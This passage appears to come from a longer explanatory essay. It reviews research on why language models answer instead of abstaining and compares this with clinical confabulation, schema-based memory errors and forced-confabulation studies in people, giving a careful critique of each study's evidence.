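This kind of check may not help with an empty slot. If someone asks who Fire Chief Daniel Marsh is, the unfamiliar name is in the question and can trigger a refusal. In the Dock Street story, the model made up the name itself, so there was no name to recognise beforehand.

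Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (*The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, 2026) looked for signs of missing information more generally. They tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, some of which had no answer. One set came with documents, but the researchers had removed one that was needed for the answer. This is much like a search that finds material on the topic but not the missing detail.

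Just before each model wrote its first token, researchers compared the score of the most likely token to begin an answer with that of the most likely token to begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". The difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer in 97.6% of cases. It also partly reflected whether an answer existed, since it was higher for a random answerable question than for a random unanswerable one about 81% of the time. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the most cautious model to 41% for the least cautious.

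Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. The components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers. Those that promoted abstaining came later and often failed to reverse the decision. Amplifying the abstaining components by up to three times reduced unsupported answers from 30% to 20%, but it also raised abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to 42%.

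Some of the results complicate this account. Before any amplification, the models wrongly abstained about as often as they wrongly answered, so they had no general bias towards invention. Switching off the components that supposedly favour answering made the models answer more often. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also help to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. If so, "favouring answers" describes only part of what they do.

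The method also depends on the model choosing, at the first token of its response to a question, whether to answer or admit ignorance. A news story begins in much the same way whether or not it will later contain an invented quotation. The model can leave the quotation out by moving on to the next fact, and no particular word marks that decision. To study it, researchers would have to take the measurement mid-story, where a quotation would normally come, and compare the results for notes that contain the fire chief's words with the results for notes that don't.

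## Does clinical confabulation fill gaps in memory?

Confabulations are honest but false statements that patients make about their own past, present or future, and actions based on those statements. In 1994 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual described them as "recitations of imaginary events to fill gaps in memory", meaning that patients make things up because they can't remember. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, called this explanation plausible but noted that nobody had formally tested it. Their own results went against it, though a later study from Schnider's group partly supported it for one form of confabulation.

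### Two patients

*Confabulation* (Moscovitch, 1995) includes part of an interview with HW, a 61-year-old man with widespread damage to both frontal lobes after an operation on a bleeding artery in the brain. HW said he had been married for about four months and had four children, the eldest aged 32. He laughed and said, "Not bad for 4 months!" Asked how this was possible, he said that he and his wife had adopted them. He had in fact been married for more than 30 years. When the interviewer told him so, he found it "very strange", but he went on to describe an earlier marriage that he said had ended in divorce. Reminded that he was a Catholic, he said the first marriage had been invalid.

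Moscovitch calls HW's claim of four months a primary confabulation, an honest answer to a question. The adoption story is a secondary confabulation, which HW produced to reconcile that answer with his knowledge that he had grown-up children. It fills a gap of a sort, since four adult children need some explanation. But a wish to fill gaps can't explain why he first said four months.

The other patient, a 58-year-old woman in the study by Schnider and colleagues, acted on her false beliefs. One morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she thought she had to look after her little boy, who had not eaten yet. Her children were all adults, and she got upset when people told her so. She also walked into another patient's room and said it was her living room. Yet when asked to recall a list of words, she added none that were not on it.

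### Causes and forms

Both patients had bled from an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, at or near the anterior communicating artery. This small vessel links the two arteries that supply the front of the brain. Bleeding there often damages the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes, and the basal forebrain just behind it. The classic cause of confabulation is Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory loss that mostly affects heavy drinkers. It results from a lack of vitamin B1, which damages the mammillary bodies and part of the thalamus, deep inside the brain.

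*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) also links confabulation to head injury, encephalitis, Alzheimer's disease and other conditions, with damage in more than 20 brain regions. Memory loss alone is not enough to cause it, because many patients with severe amnesia never confabulate.

Armin Schnider, a neurologist in Geneva, distinguishes four forms:

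- **Intrusions** are false items in a memory test. A 42-year-old woman with a head injury produced 37 wrong words when recalling a list, many of them from other tests, but never confabulated in conversation.
- **Momentary confabulations** are false recollections that a patient voices, mostly in answer to a question. A 53-year-old woman invented unrealistic plans for the day when staff asked about them, but never tried to carry them out.
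- **Behaviourally spontaneous confabulations** are ones that the patient acts upon, like the mother with the suitcase. These patients are also disoriented, and may not know the date or that they are in hospital.
- **Fantastic confabulations** make no sense in the real world. A 34-year-old man whose brain had lost oxygen during a cardiac arrest said that armed soldiers had landed a helicopter in his garden because he was a spy.

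The forms overlap, since most patients who act on their confabulations also voice them when asked. The older term "provoked confabulation" is more confusing, because many authors use it for wrong answers to questions, but Schnider and colleagues used it in 1996 for intrusions in a word list. A finding about "provoked" confabulation in one paper may therefore not apply to another.

### Four ways to explain a wrong answer

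Suppose a woman who has been in hospital for a month says she went to the office yesterday. According to the gap-filling theory, she finds no memory of yesterday and invents a day at work to hide this. The German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer proposed this in 1901 and wrote of confabulation from embarrassment. In later versions, the motive is a wish to make an illness look milder than it is. Arnold Pick suggested in 1921 that the brain might fill gaps in memory automatically, without any such motive, as it fills the blind spot in vision.

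Moscovitch objects to the embarrassment theory, arguing that most confabulating patients with brain injuries are too indifferent to their condition to be defending themselves against anxiety. HW, for example, laughed at his own contradictions. *Confabulations (II)*, a review of the competing models, calls the early theories based on a need to fill gaps outdated but notes that interest in emotion and motivation has returned.

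Moscovitch's own theory is about how people search their memories, which he calls strategic retrieval when the search takes deliberate effort. Sometimes a cue brings up a memory automatically. If it doesn't, a person has to work out where to look, for example by recalling what day it was, and then check whether the result answers the question and fits what else they know. The word "yesterday" might remind a healthy patient of the office too, but she would reject that answer on remembering that she is in hospital, whereas a confabulating patient gives it without checking. The theory also explains why such patients often don't answer questions they could have answered, since they may fail to start the search.

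Paul Burgess and Tim Shallice developed a similar theory, in which one set of processes specifies the memory to look for and another checks what comes back. In Asaf Gilboa's later version, *Strategic retrieval, confabulations, and delusions* (2009), confabulation requires several failures at once. The essential ones include faults in a rapid, preconscious "feeling of rightness", in slower conscious checking, and in control over whether to act on a memory.

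Schnider puts the failure earlier, in a process he calls reality filtering. Memories of the office come to mind whether or not they are relevant, and within about 200 to 300 milliseconds the orbitofrontal cortex normally sorts out those that don't concern the present. When this filtering fails, the memory of work feels like part of the current situation, so the patient honestly reports it and may set off for the office.

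Gianfranco Dalla Barba attributes confabulation to a disturbance of temporal consciousness, the awareness that places events in one's own past, present or future. Temporal consciousness normally applies to single events, such as last Tuesday's meeting, while a different kind of awareness applies to general knowledge, such as what meetings are like. In confabulation, the patient can't retrieve the single event, so temporal consciousness is applied to a repeated one instead. For example, a patient who went to the office hundreds of times experiences that routine as something that happened yesterday.

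Schnider's group considers reality filtering compatible with the main ideas of the monitoring and temporal theories. But only in the first theory is the missing memory itself the reason for the false one.

### "Who is Princess Lolita?"

To test gap-filling, an experimenter has to know that the patient has a gap. An earlier study by Mercer and colleagues (1977) tried to ensure this by asking very hard questions. When patients said they didn't know, the examiner later asked again and pretended that they had answered the first time. The number of answers they then gave was unrelated to how much they confabulated. But the examiner also pressured them to answer, and could only assume that they really didn't know.

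Schnider and colleagues gave patients a questionnaire with 15 ordinary questions, such as "Who is Prince Charles?", and 15 questions about people, places and words that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?", "Where is Premont?" and "What is a water-cove?". Nobody can have a memory of Princess Lolita, so any explanation of who she is fills a gap. The examiner told the patients to answer as well as they could.

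The study had 16 patients with severe amnesia, six of whom had acted on their confabulations. One of the six did not take this test.

| Group | People tested | Average fake questions answered, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who acted on confabulations | 5 | 3.2 |
| Other amnesic patients | 10 | 1.1 |
| Healthy controls | 12 | 0.8 |

The differences were not statistically significant (P = 0.50), and the researchers concluded that a desire to fill gaps indiscriminately is not a common mechanism of confabulation. That is a reasonable reading, but with just five patients, only a huge difference would have been significant. The patients also varied widely, which the averages don't show. The published mean, median and range imply that they answered 0, 0, 1, 7 and 8 of the fake questions, so two of them seem to have had a marked tendency to fill gaps. Two others answered none, including a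 man who had asked to use a doctor's telephone to arrange an imaginary deer hunt.

The same study tested whether confabulating patients have a gap in memory to fill. Patients saw long series of pictures, shapes or made-up words and had to spot the ones that came back, usually about 20 items later. Some patients who acted on their confabulations did as well as healthy people. They had stored the new information, although they couldn't recall a word list after a delay. Their problem was finding memories or telling which ones were relevant.

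Most people can admit they have never heard of Princess Lolita, but they may find it awkward not to know what they had for dinner last night. Asking about the princess can show that patients don't answer everything, but it can't rule out a narrower tendency to fill the gaps that a person would be ashamed of.

### The link with momentary confabulation

Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012) used the fake questions again in *Forms of confabulation*, a larger study that measured each form separately. They tested 29 amnesic patients in a rehabilitation hospital after a first brain injury. Nine had a ruptured aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery, seven had suffered a lack of oxygen, and three had Wernicke–Korsakoff syndrome. Ten patients acted on their confabulations and were disoriented. One, the man with the helicopter, had fantastic confabulations.

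The researchers measured momentary confabulation with a questionnaire by Dalla Barba. It asks about the patient's own life, general knowledge, and the current time and place, and healthy people normally give no confabulated answers. All 19 patients who took it confabulated at least once. The researchers compared the number of confabulations with the number of fake questions answered and with other measures:

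| Measure | Correlation with momentary confabulation |
|---|---|
| Fake questions answered | 0.69 |
| Extra time needed to switch between numbers and letters | 0.86 |
| Confusing earlier pictures with current ones | 0.69 |
| Intrusions in a word list | 0.22 (not significant) |

The correlation with fake answers was still 0.59 after the researchers removed the general-knowledge questions from Dalla Barba's questionnaire. They concluded that some momentary confabulations reflect a tendency, "conscious or not", to fill gaps in memory. They didn't claim to know whether embarrassment, a wish to look well or Pick's automatic process caused this tendency.

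The positive result from 2012 does not contradict the 1996 result. In 2012, too, patients who acted on their confabulations did not answer significantly more fake questions than the rest (1.0 against 0.4 on average). The positive result comes from relating the number of wrong answers on one questionnaire to the number on the other, regardless of whether patients acted on their confabulations. Acting on a confabulation, for example by leaving for an imaginary meeting, can occur without an inclination to explain who Princess Lolita is, and that inclination can occur in patients who don't act on their confabulations.

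The correlation depends heavily on one patient, though. The paper prints each patient's scores, and 15 people have scores on both questionnaires. Eleven of them answered none of the fake questions, although all 15 had confabulated on the other questionnaire. The man with fantastic confabulations had the highest score on both, with 21 confabulations and answers to five fake questions. Without him, the correlation falls from 0.69 to about 0.30, and a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance among 14 people roughly 30% of the time. His brain injury had impaired nearly everything the researchers tested, so his two high scores may have no special connection.

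The same caution applies to the other correlations. The 0.86 comes from the trail making test, in which people first connect numbers in order and then alternate between numbers and letters. The difference in time between the two parts measures mental flexibility. The man with fantastic confabulations needed 405 seconds for the second part, so he may have strengthened this correlation as well. Nahum and colleagues also report that fake answers and errors in a drawing task together explained 87% of the variation in momentary confabulation. But a computer procedure selected those two measures from a long list using data from little more than a dozen patients, and results obtained this way often fail to replicate in new patients.

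The study also contains evidence against a general urge to fill gaps. Dalla Barba's questionnaire includes questions to which the right answer is "I don't know", such as "what did you do on March 13, 1985?" in the Spanish version. Patients confabulated answers to these questions so rarely that Nahum and colleagues did not analyse them separately. The patients could have answered with one of their many old routines, but they gave false answers mostly to questions that a healthy person could answer.

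### Confused times or unchecked memories?

If gap-filling doesn't explain why some patients act on false memories, Schnider's reality filter may. Nahum and colleagues tested it with two tasks. In the first, patients looked at a long series of pictures and said which ones had appeared before. About an hour later they saw the same pictures in a different order and had to count only repetitions within the new series. By then every picture was familiar, so familiarity was no longer any help. The score for temporal context confusion is

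TCC = FP₂/H₂ − FP₁/H₁

where H is the number of repeated pictures that the patient correctly recognised, FP is the number of false alarms, and the subscripts stand for the first and second series. For example, a patient with 36 hits and 4 false alarms in the first series, then 35 hits and 21 false alarms in the second, scores 0.60 − 0.11 = 0.49. Patients who acted on their confabulations averaged 0.52 and other amnesic patients 0.18. In the 1996 study, which used a slightly different version, the two groups did not overlap at all.

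In the second task, participants saw two faces and predicted which would have a black disk on its nose. The disk stayed with one face for several turns and then moved to the other. After the disk had failed to appear on the old face, patients who acted on their confabulations still chose that face 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. Nahum and colleagues compare this with a patient who stays convinced that they have a business meeting even though it never takes place. A rule combining the error rate on this task with delayed recall of a word list correctly classified 93% of the patients, but the researchers had derived the rule from those same patients.

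Gilboa and colleagues challenged this account in 2006, in a study that tested temporal confusion and strategic retrieval as competing explanations. They asked patients to retell fairy tales and Bible stories. A fairy tale isn't tied to a time in the patient's life, so a patient who only confuses past and present should tell it correctly, while one who fails to check memories should make errors. Patients who had acted inappropriately on their confabulations gave more false details than those who hadn't. Temporal confusion was not a reliable sign of confabulation.

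Schnider's group replies that the severity of amnesia matters. In the 2012 study, patients who acted on their confabulations also had worse delayed recall than the others, and temporal confusion may be a poor predictor when researchers don't account for such differences. The group also points out that even patients with extreme confusion about reality may make no errors about general knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which all retrieval goes unchecked. In their own sample, 18 of 19 patients confabulated about events and only five about general knowledge.

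The two accounts may each be right about different patients. Poor checking explains errors in telling a fairy tale better than confusion about time does, while a failure of the reality filter better explains why a patient insists on leaving for work. In both accounts, the patient recalls a wrong memory and fails to reject it, so the missing memory plays little part.

### Habits taken for single events

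In the studies that Dalla Barba and La Corte review, most confabulations were about the patient's own routines. This suggests that patients don't just make up whatever would satisfy a listener, since such stories might be about anything. When asked about the previous day, hospital patients often said that they had gone to work or had dinner at home "as usual". Dalla Barba and colleagues call this habits confabulation, because the patient mistakes something that happened many times for a single event. Less than 5% of the confabulations were bizarre or fantastic.

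Confabulated stories can be easy to believe. One patient, MG, told a radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend, whose neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing. Another patient, a 67-year-old with Korsakoff's syndrome, gave an ordinary-sounding account of how her illness had begun. She said a sore throat had kept her off school and her mother had called the doctor.

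Serra and colleagues had patients study some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients, unlike other amnesic patients, later mistook the repeated items for ones they had seen only once. Dalla Barba's theory predicts this mistake, which occurred in a task where patients had nothing embarrassing to hide.

The theory does not easily explain MG's case, since there is no evidence that he ever took a friend to a neurology ward. Dalla Barba and La Corte suggest that when no habit fits the situation, the damaged system may instead produce the best plausible explanation of it. This is quite close to gap-filling, and it makes the theory harder to refute, because either a habit or an invention would now be consistent with it.

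Dalla Barba and La Corte's strongest evidence against simple gap-filling concerns the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that people need to form memories of events. Patients who have completely lost it on both sides have enormous gaps in memory but don't confabulate. If gaps caused confabulation, these patients should confabulate more than anyone. A review of 79 confabulating patients found none with damage to the hippocampus. Later reports include some with partial damage, so Dalla Barba and La Corte claim only that confabulation requires part of the hippocampus to survive. Patients seem to need some functioning memory system to produce a false memory.

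### Training patients to check

If confabulating patients fail to check what they remember, training them to check should help. Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017) tried this with 20 patients in Granada who had confabulated for at least three months, and reported the results in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*. Ten patients received nine sessions over three weeks, while the other ten waited without treatment for the same period.

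In each session, patients studied 12 items, such as words, news stories or photographs of themselves. They recalled the items immediately and again after ten minutes, and said where each had come from. The therapist then pointed out every error and showed patients the original items, so that they had no reason to doubt the correction. The therapist also told patients to think before answering, because "not answering is better than guessing".

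Before and after the three weeks, both groups did three similar sessions without feedback. The table gives the average number of responses of each type:

| Response | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

Confabulations in the treated group fell by nearly three quarters. Five of the waiting patients later had the treatment and averaged 11.0 confabulations afterwards. Relatives reported fewer arguments and less need for supervision. All 15 treated patients had acted on their confabulations before treatment, and only two still did so afterwards, once a week or less.

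The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to gap-filling. When discouraged from guessing, these patients left slightly fewer questions unanswered and gave about 21 more correct answers. If they had been inventing answers because they had nothing to say, they should have left more questions unanswered. Instead, they could now often find the right memory where they had confabulated before. Better attention while studying the items may have contributed. But on a separate word-list test the patients recalled no more words than before, while their intrusions in free recall fell from 11.8 to 5.4, which suggests they were rejecting more wrong words.

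The waiting group's answers look more like gap-filling. After three weeks, these patients left about ten fewer questions unanswered, but gave only one more correct answer and nearly six more confabulations. Triviño and colleagues think leaving patients to confabulate may encourage them to do it more.

The trial was small, and its design could have biased the results. A neuropsychologist assigned patients to groups in sequence, and later by where they lived, rather than at random. The therapist knew which group each patient was in. The waiting group received no alternative therapy, so some of the benefit could have come from attention or encouragement. The researchers analysed the first 12 patients before recruiting the rest, and registered the trial only after they had the results. They followed up five patients, three of them for three months. Those three averaged 14.7 confabulations, more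 than the treated group had immediately after treatment. The trial also excluded anyone with a history of alcohol abuse, so the results may not apply to Korsakoff's syndrome.

### Which gaps patients fill

Bonhoeffer's theory claims that patients confabulate to fill gaps in memory, and that they do so out of embarrassment. The evidence for embarrassment is poor. Many patients show no concern about their errors, and no study described here measured embarrassment and found that it led to confabulation. But a patient who invents plans only when staff ask about them may still be trying to avoid embarrassment, and the fake questions can't rule that out.

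Some patients are generally ready to answer questions without knowing the answer. Five of the 25 who took the fake-question test in 2012 answered at least one fake question. This readiness may add to their momentary confabulations, but the correlation that supports the link depends largely on one man. The readiness doesn't distinguish patients who act on their confabulations from other amnesic patients, and it has no known connection with intrusions. Schnider and colleagues suggested in 1996 that intrusions arise when patients search a poor memory hard and bring up more wrong words along with the right ones. They had found that intrusions were more common in patients with better recall, but the 2012 study did not replicate this.

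Filling a gap can also just mean that a wrong memory appears in place of the right one. Most momentary confabulations about the patient's own life fit this description, as do behaviourally spontaneous ones. For example, the woman who packed her suitcase had once had a little boy to feed. But this description doesn't identify the cause, since the patient may have the right memory and fail to find it, or may never notice that anything is missing. HW's adopted children are a better example of what Bonhoeffer had in mind, because HW could see that something was missing from his story.

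## Do schemas and forced answers give people false details?

Healthy people also remember things that nobody told them. The best-known demonstration comes from *Remembering* (1932), by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. English readers read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story whose plot seemed strange to them, and retold it at intervals of minutes to years. The retellings became shorter and more conventional. Canoes turned into boats, and the ghosts often disappeared or acquired a rational explanation. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a story from a few surviving details and a schema, their general knowledge of how such things go, rather than replaying a stored copy.

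*The Cognitive Neuroscience of Constructive Memory* (Schacter, Norman and Koutstaal, 1998) discusses false recognition (mistaking something new for something seen before) and clinical confabulation as errors that reveal how people rebuild memories. Experiments on patients give little support to the idea that confabulation is this normal rebuilding done to excess. If it were, brain damage should leave patients' schemas working but remove the memories that normally keep those schemas in check.

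Bartlett's book describes healthy readers' retellings but gives few error rates, and the readers all brought much the same expectations to the story. Owens, Bower and Black (1979), in *The "soap opera" effect in story recall*, varied the expectations. Everyone read about the same dull activities, but only some readers knew what was worrying the character, such as an unwanted pregnancy. Those readers later distorted many of the neutral actions when recalling the story and when trying to recognise sentences from it. The design resembles the comparison behind Δ, but the study measured distortions of actions in the text, not details added to empty slots.

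### Actions the story never mentioned

Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, came closer to measuring filled slots. To check whether people agree on what a script contains, they first asked students to list about 20 things that people generally do on occasions such as a restaurant meal or a lecture. The 33 students who described a restaurant meal mentioned 730 actions, and only four were mentioned by just one student.

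For the memory experiments, the researchers wrote nine scripts of about 20 actions each and turned each script into three short stories. The script for visiting a health professional, for example, became visits to a doctor, a dentist and a chiropractor. Each story stated only about eight of the script's actions. In the doctor story, John checks in with the receptionist, looks through some magazines, undresses when the nurse asks and gets a prescription. The story doesn't mention him entering the office or the nurse taking his blood pressure. The researchers therefore knew which actions each story left out before they tested anyone's recall.

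Eighteen students at California State University, Sacramento, each read 18 of these stories in ten minutes. They read one version of some scripts and two or three versions of others. After 20 minutes on another task, they saw each title and had one minute to write down its story, word for word if possible and otherwise in substance. The table gives the average number of actions they recalled per story.

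| Versions of the script read | Stated actions | Unstated script actions | Other actions | Unstated share of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.03 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 19% |
| Two | 2.27 | 1.26 | 0.35 | 31% |
| Three | 2.56 | 1.16 | 0.36 | 28% |

Even after reading only one version, the students took about a fifth of what they recalled from the script and not from the story. Still, the text had much more influence than the script. Readers of one version recalled 38% of the eight stated actions but only about 7% of the dozen or so unstated ones. (Twelve is a rough figure, since nobody can say exactly how many actions a script has.)

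The one-version row is also the best evidence for gap-filling, because students who read more than one version could have mixed up the stories. A student who had read that Bill arrived at the dentist's might write that John arrived at the doctor's, taking the action from the wrong story. Some additions may also have been loose paraphrase, since the instructions allowed students to give the substance of anything they couldn't remember exactly.

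A recognition test reduces the second problem, because people judge directly whether they read a given sentence. In the next experiment, 45 Stanford students read the same stories and, half an hour later, rated each sentence from 1 (very sure they had not read it) to 7 (very sure they had). Readers of one version gave stated actions an average of 5.46, unstated script actions 3.91 and false statements 1.71. The rating for unstated actions rose to 4.62 after two versions and 4.81 after three.

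The scale's midpoint is 4, so readers of one version were on average unsure whether they had read the unstated actions. Reading related stories made them more inclined to believe they had. Confusion between stories can't explain all of that rise, because the average rating for test actions that appeared in none of the versions also rose, from 3.49 after one version to 4.75 after two or three. The researchers noticed this only after collecting the data, and they caution that they had not balanced the materials for that comparison.

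The false statements are a weaker control than they look. Most of them paired a person or place with the wrong action, so a reader could reject them by remembering the story, whereas an unstated script action doesn't contradict the story. A better control would be an action that the story neither states nor rules out and that isn't part of the script, like the hydrant number in the proposed experiment on news writing.

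### When does the gap get filled?

A reader could supply the missing actions while reading or only later, when trying to remember. Bower and colleagues compared two models of this.

In the full-copy model, the reader stores a complete copy of the script for each story. The copy contains the actions stated in the text, each with a mark, and typical values for everything else. When the marks fade, the reader can no longer tell which actions came from the text. But John's visit to the doctor and Bill's visit to the dentist would be separate copies, so the model doesn't explain why reading about Bill causes errors about John.

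The partial-copy model can explain it. The reader stores only the stated sentences, while the general script in memory becomes more active, especially at the actions the story mentioned. Faced with a test sentence, the reader goes through up to three steps:

1. Look for the sentence among those stored from the story. If it is there, accept it with confidence.
2. If it isn't there, look for a matching action in the script. If there is none, reject the sentence with confidence.
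3. If the script does contain the action, check how active it is. Accept the sentence if the activity is high and reject it if it is low, in either case with less confidence.

Both stories activate the same script, so each can cause errors about the other. On this account, the reader's record of John's visit contains nothing false until someone asks about it. The error occurs at the third step, where the reader recognizes an action as familiar but doesn't detect the source of that familiarity.

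The researchers expected that stating more actions from a scene would produce more false recognition of the unstated ones, but in a pilot, stating two produced less than stating one. Perhaps a fuller description leaves people with a better memory to check against. In another experiment, people remembered deviations that affected a character's goal better than they remembered routine actions, so a script doesn't simply replace the unusual parts of a story in memory.

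It is well established that people can recall or recognise typical actions that nobody stated. *Memory for scripts in young and older adults* cites further experiments that found this effect.

### Do patients fall back on schemas?

The patients who told Dalla Barba's group that they had gone to work "as usual" also seem to have followed a schema. If memory loss makes people rely more on schemas, patients should make more errors that fit the situation and fewer that don't. Researchers have looked for this pattern mainly in people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower, inner part of the frontal lobes, which overlaps the orbitofrontal cortex.

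In *Schema Representation in Patients with Ventromedial PFC Lesions* (2014), Ghosh, Moscovitch and colleagues asked ten patients with these lesions to judge whether words fitted a schema, which was going to bed in one task and visiting a doctor in the other. Some words in the second task fitted only the schema from the first. The four patients who were confabulating, or had done so in the past, had trouble rejecting those words, while the other six did about as well as healthy people.

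These four patients were filling the current schema with material from the wrong one. A hospital patient who talks about a day at the office does something similar, using a schema for work in the wrong situation. But the result also resembles the confusion of earlier and current pictures in Schnider's task. A failure to set aside what used to be relevant would produce both errors, even without a special problem with schemas.

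The same four patients also misjudged words that were not left over from the earlier task, which suggests that their problem was with schemas and that they had a poor grasp of what belonged to the current one. Four people are too few to settle the matter, but the contrast with the other six shows that damage to this area doesn't always impair the use of schemas.

In *False recall is reduced by damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Warren, Jones and colleagues used a task that reliably produces false memories in healthy people. Participants study a list of words with a common theme, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and many later recall a related word that was not on the list, such as "sleep". Patients with the damage made this error less often than healthy people, the opposite of what we would expect if the damage made people rely more on schemas.

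A person has to form and keep a sense of the theme to make the error, so patients may make it less often because they have lost the theme as well as the words. Patients with damage to the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, seem to perform similarly on this task, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018). The reduction may therefore be a common result of poor memory rather than a specific effect of prefrontal damage.

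Together, the two experiments suggest that the damage can reduce errors that fit the current theme, and that some patients accept more items from the wrong theme. This is nearly the opposite of filling a gap with the right schema. It is also consistent with the case of the woman with the packed suitcase, who added no words when she recalled a list.

### A balloon and a lost watch

A patient might still use schemas when inventing an event without a list to remember. Stendardi, Reale and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Modulation of Semantic Coherence in vmPFC Patients' Mental Constructions*, tested this by asking people in Italy to imagine events. In the first experiment, participants saw an object, such as a balloon or a shopping trolley, and described a scene around it and something that might happen there. For the second, the researchers reanalysed earlier data in which each cue was a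 sentence about a future event, such as looking for a lost watch.

The researchers expected that damaged schemas would make the stories less coherent. They used a language model to turn each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then compared neighbouring sentences. For a story with *n* sentences and vectors *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, local coherence is

*C* = [cos(*s*₁, *s*₂) + cos(*s*₂, *s*₃) + … + cos(*s*ₙ₋₁, *s*ₙ)] / (*n* − 1)

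The cosine is higher when two sentences are closer in meaning, so a story that keeps to one subject scores higher than one that jumps around. The averages were as follows:

| Cue | Ventromedial prefrontal damage | Damage elsewhere | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Sentence | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

When the cue was an object, the patients told less coherent stories than anyone else and stayed closer to the object itself. When it was a sentence, their stories were more coherent than those of healthy people. Stendardi and colleagues suggest that a balloon alone doesn't activate the schema of a birthday party in these patients, while a sentence supplies most of the event. In their view, the schema that the sentence activates is degraded and reduced to its main actions, so the stories are highly coherent because they lack the details that could lead them off topic.

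The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the second result is weak. The analysis excluded stories of fewer than three sentences, which left only four patients with ventromedial damage in the sentence experiment and seven in the object experiment. Patients with damage elsewhere also scored higher than healthy people in both experiments, and the sentence experiment showed no clear difference between the two patient groups. Brain injury in general may therefore explain part of the rise in coherence. Stendardi and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the two datasets might explain the results, and that an earlier study with human raters found these patients' speech as coherent as other people's.

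The participants were also imagining events on request, so none of their stories was a false memory. The experiments are mainly evidence against the assumption that a patient with a failing memory can draw on a complete, well-chosen schema to fill the gaps. They don't rule out that schemas contribute to confabulation. McCormick and colleagues consider this possible, but point out that researchers know little about whether patients even picture the events they describe.

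### Witnesses who must answer

People sometimes invent details because someone insists on an answer. Police may press a reluctant witness because they believe the witness knows more. Psychologists imitate this by showing healthy people a film and asking about things that never happened in it. A witness who would rather not answer has to guess, much as a model has to enter something in a required field.

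In *Memorial Consequences of Forced Confabulation* (1998), Ackil and Zaragoza showed children and college students a film, then made them answer questions about events that weren't in it. A week later, many participants remembered their forced answers as part of the film, children more so than adults.

An interviewer can strengthen the effect by approving of the answer. Zaragoza, Payment and colleagues (2001), in *Interviewing Witnesses*, interviewed adults face to face about a film. The interviewer repeated the forced answers, confirming some as correct and saying only "O.K." to others. The participants knew they were making things up, but a week later they had false memories of some of the inventions. Confirmation made these memories more common and increased people's confidence in them. It also made people more likely to bring up the inventions unprompted one to two months later.

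These experiments mostly concerned limited details. In 2008, Zaragoza's laboratory made witnesses invent whole events, with people, places and actions they had never seen. The witnesses resisted vehemently. After a week, only a few of the inventions had become false memories, but after eight weeks they freely reported their inventions nearly half the time.

*Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (2023), a meta-analysis of laboratory studies, found that forced answers lead to false memories, and that false memories of whole events need a longer delay, as in the 2008 experiment. It was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers had the results.

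In the meta-analysis, the effect appeared mainly in within-subject designs, which compare different items for the same person. A typical study of this kind asks a witness about some invented events and never mentions others. For the events it asks about, the witness has both heard a misleading question and given an answer. For example, "What was the logo on the perpetrator's shirt?" implies that there was a logo. According to the meta-analysis, such misinformation might cause the effect. Comparing two groups who hear the same question, only one of which may decline to answer, better isolates the pressure to answer.

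The other caution is that voluntary guesses produced more false memories than forced ones. A witness who is free to say "I don't know" will mostly answer when something comes to mind that feels like a memory. A witness who has to answer every question also makes guesses that don't feel like memories, and these are easier to forget or disown. The two sets of answers therefore differ before any later test, so the result doesn't show that pressure protects against false memories. Pressure can still create more of them in total, because it produces more answers.

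### From an answer to a memory

In 2012, psychologists at Claremont Graduate University tried to distinguish a change in memory from a greater readiness to say yes. Their 102 participants watched a five-minute film of a carjacking, then answered 14 questions about things it showed and six about things it didn't, including a logo. One group could answer "don't know", while the other had to give an answer to every question. A week later, everyone answered yes-or-no questions that included their own earlier answers and common answers from other people.

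The analysis used signal detection theory, which separates a person's criterion (how familiar an item must feel before they say yes) from their sensitivity (how well they can tell one kind of item from another). Forced guessing lowered both, and the researchers concluded that it changes memory itself.

The result for sensitivity is harder to interpret than the lower criterion. For the six questions with no true answer, the analysis treated each person's own earlier answer as the item to detect. Lower sensitivity therefore means that people who had been forced to guess were worse at recognizing their own inventions, so their memories of those inventions were weaker. For the other questions, the forced group's correct answers would have included more lucky guesses, which rest on weaker memories from the start. A comparison between the groups can't fully separate harm caused by the guessing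 from this difference in what they had to remember.

The experiment has more direct evidence that people tend to later accept wrong answers they have given. When participants answered a question about the film wrongly, they later accepted their own wrong answer 39% of the time and other people's wrong answers 26% of the time. Some of this difference may have existed before they answered, though, since people tend to choose a wrong answer that already seems plausible to them.

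The researchers excluded seven participants from the analysis, including three in the forced group, because they replied that something in a question had not been in the film. Those replies were correct but broke the instructions. The results therefore describe only witnesses who went along with the questions.

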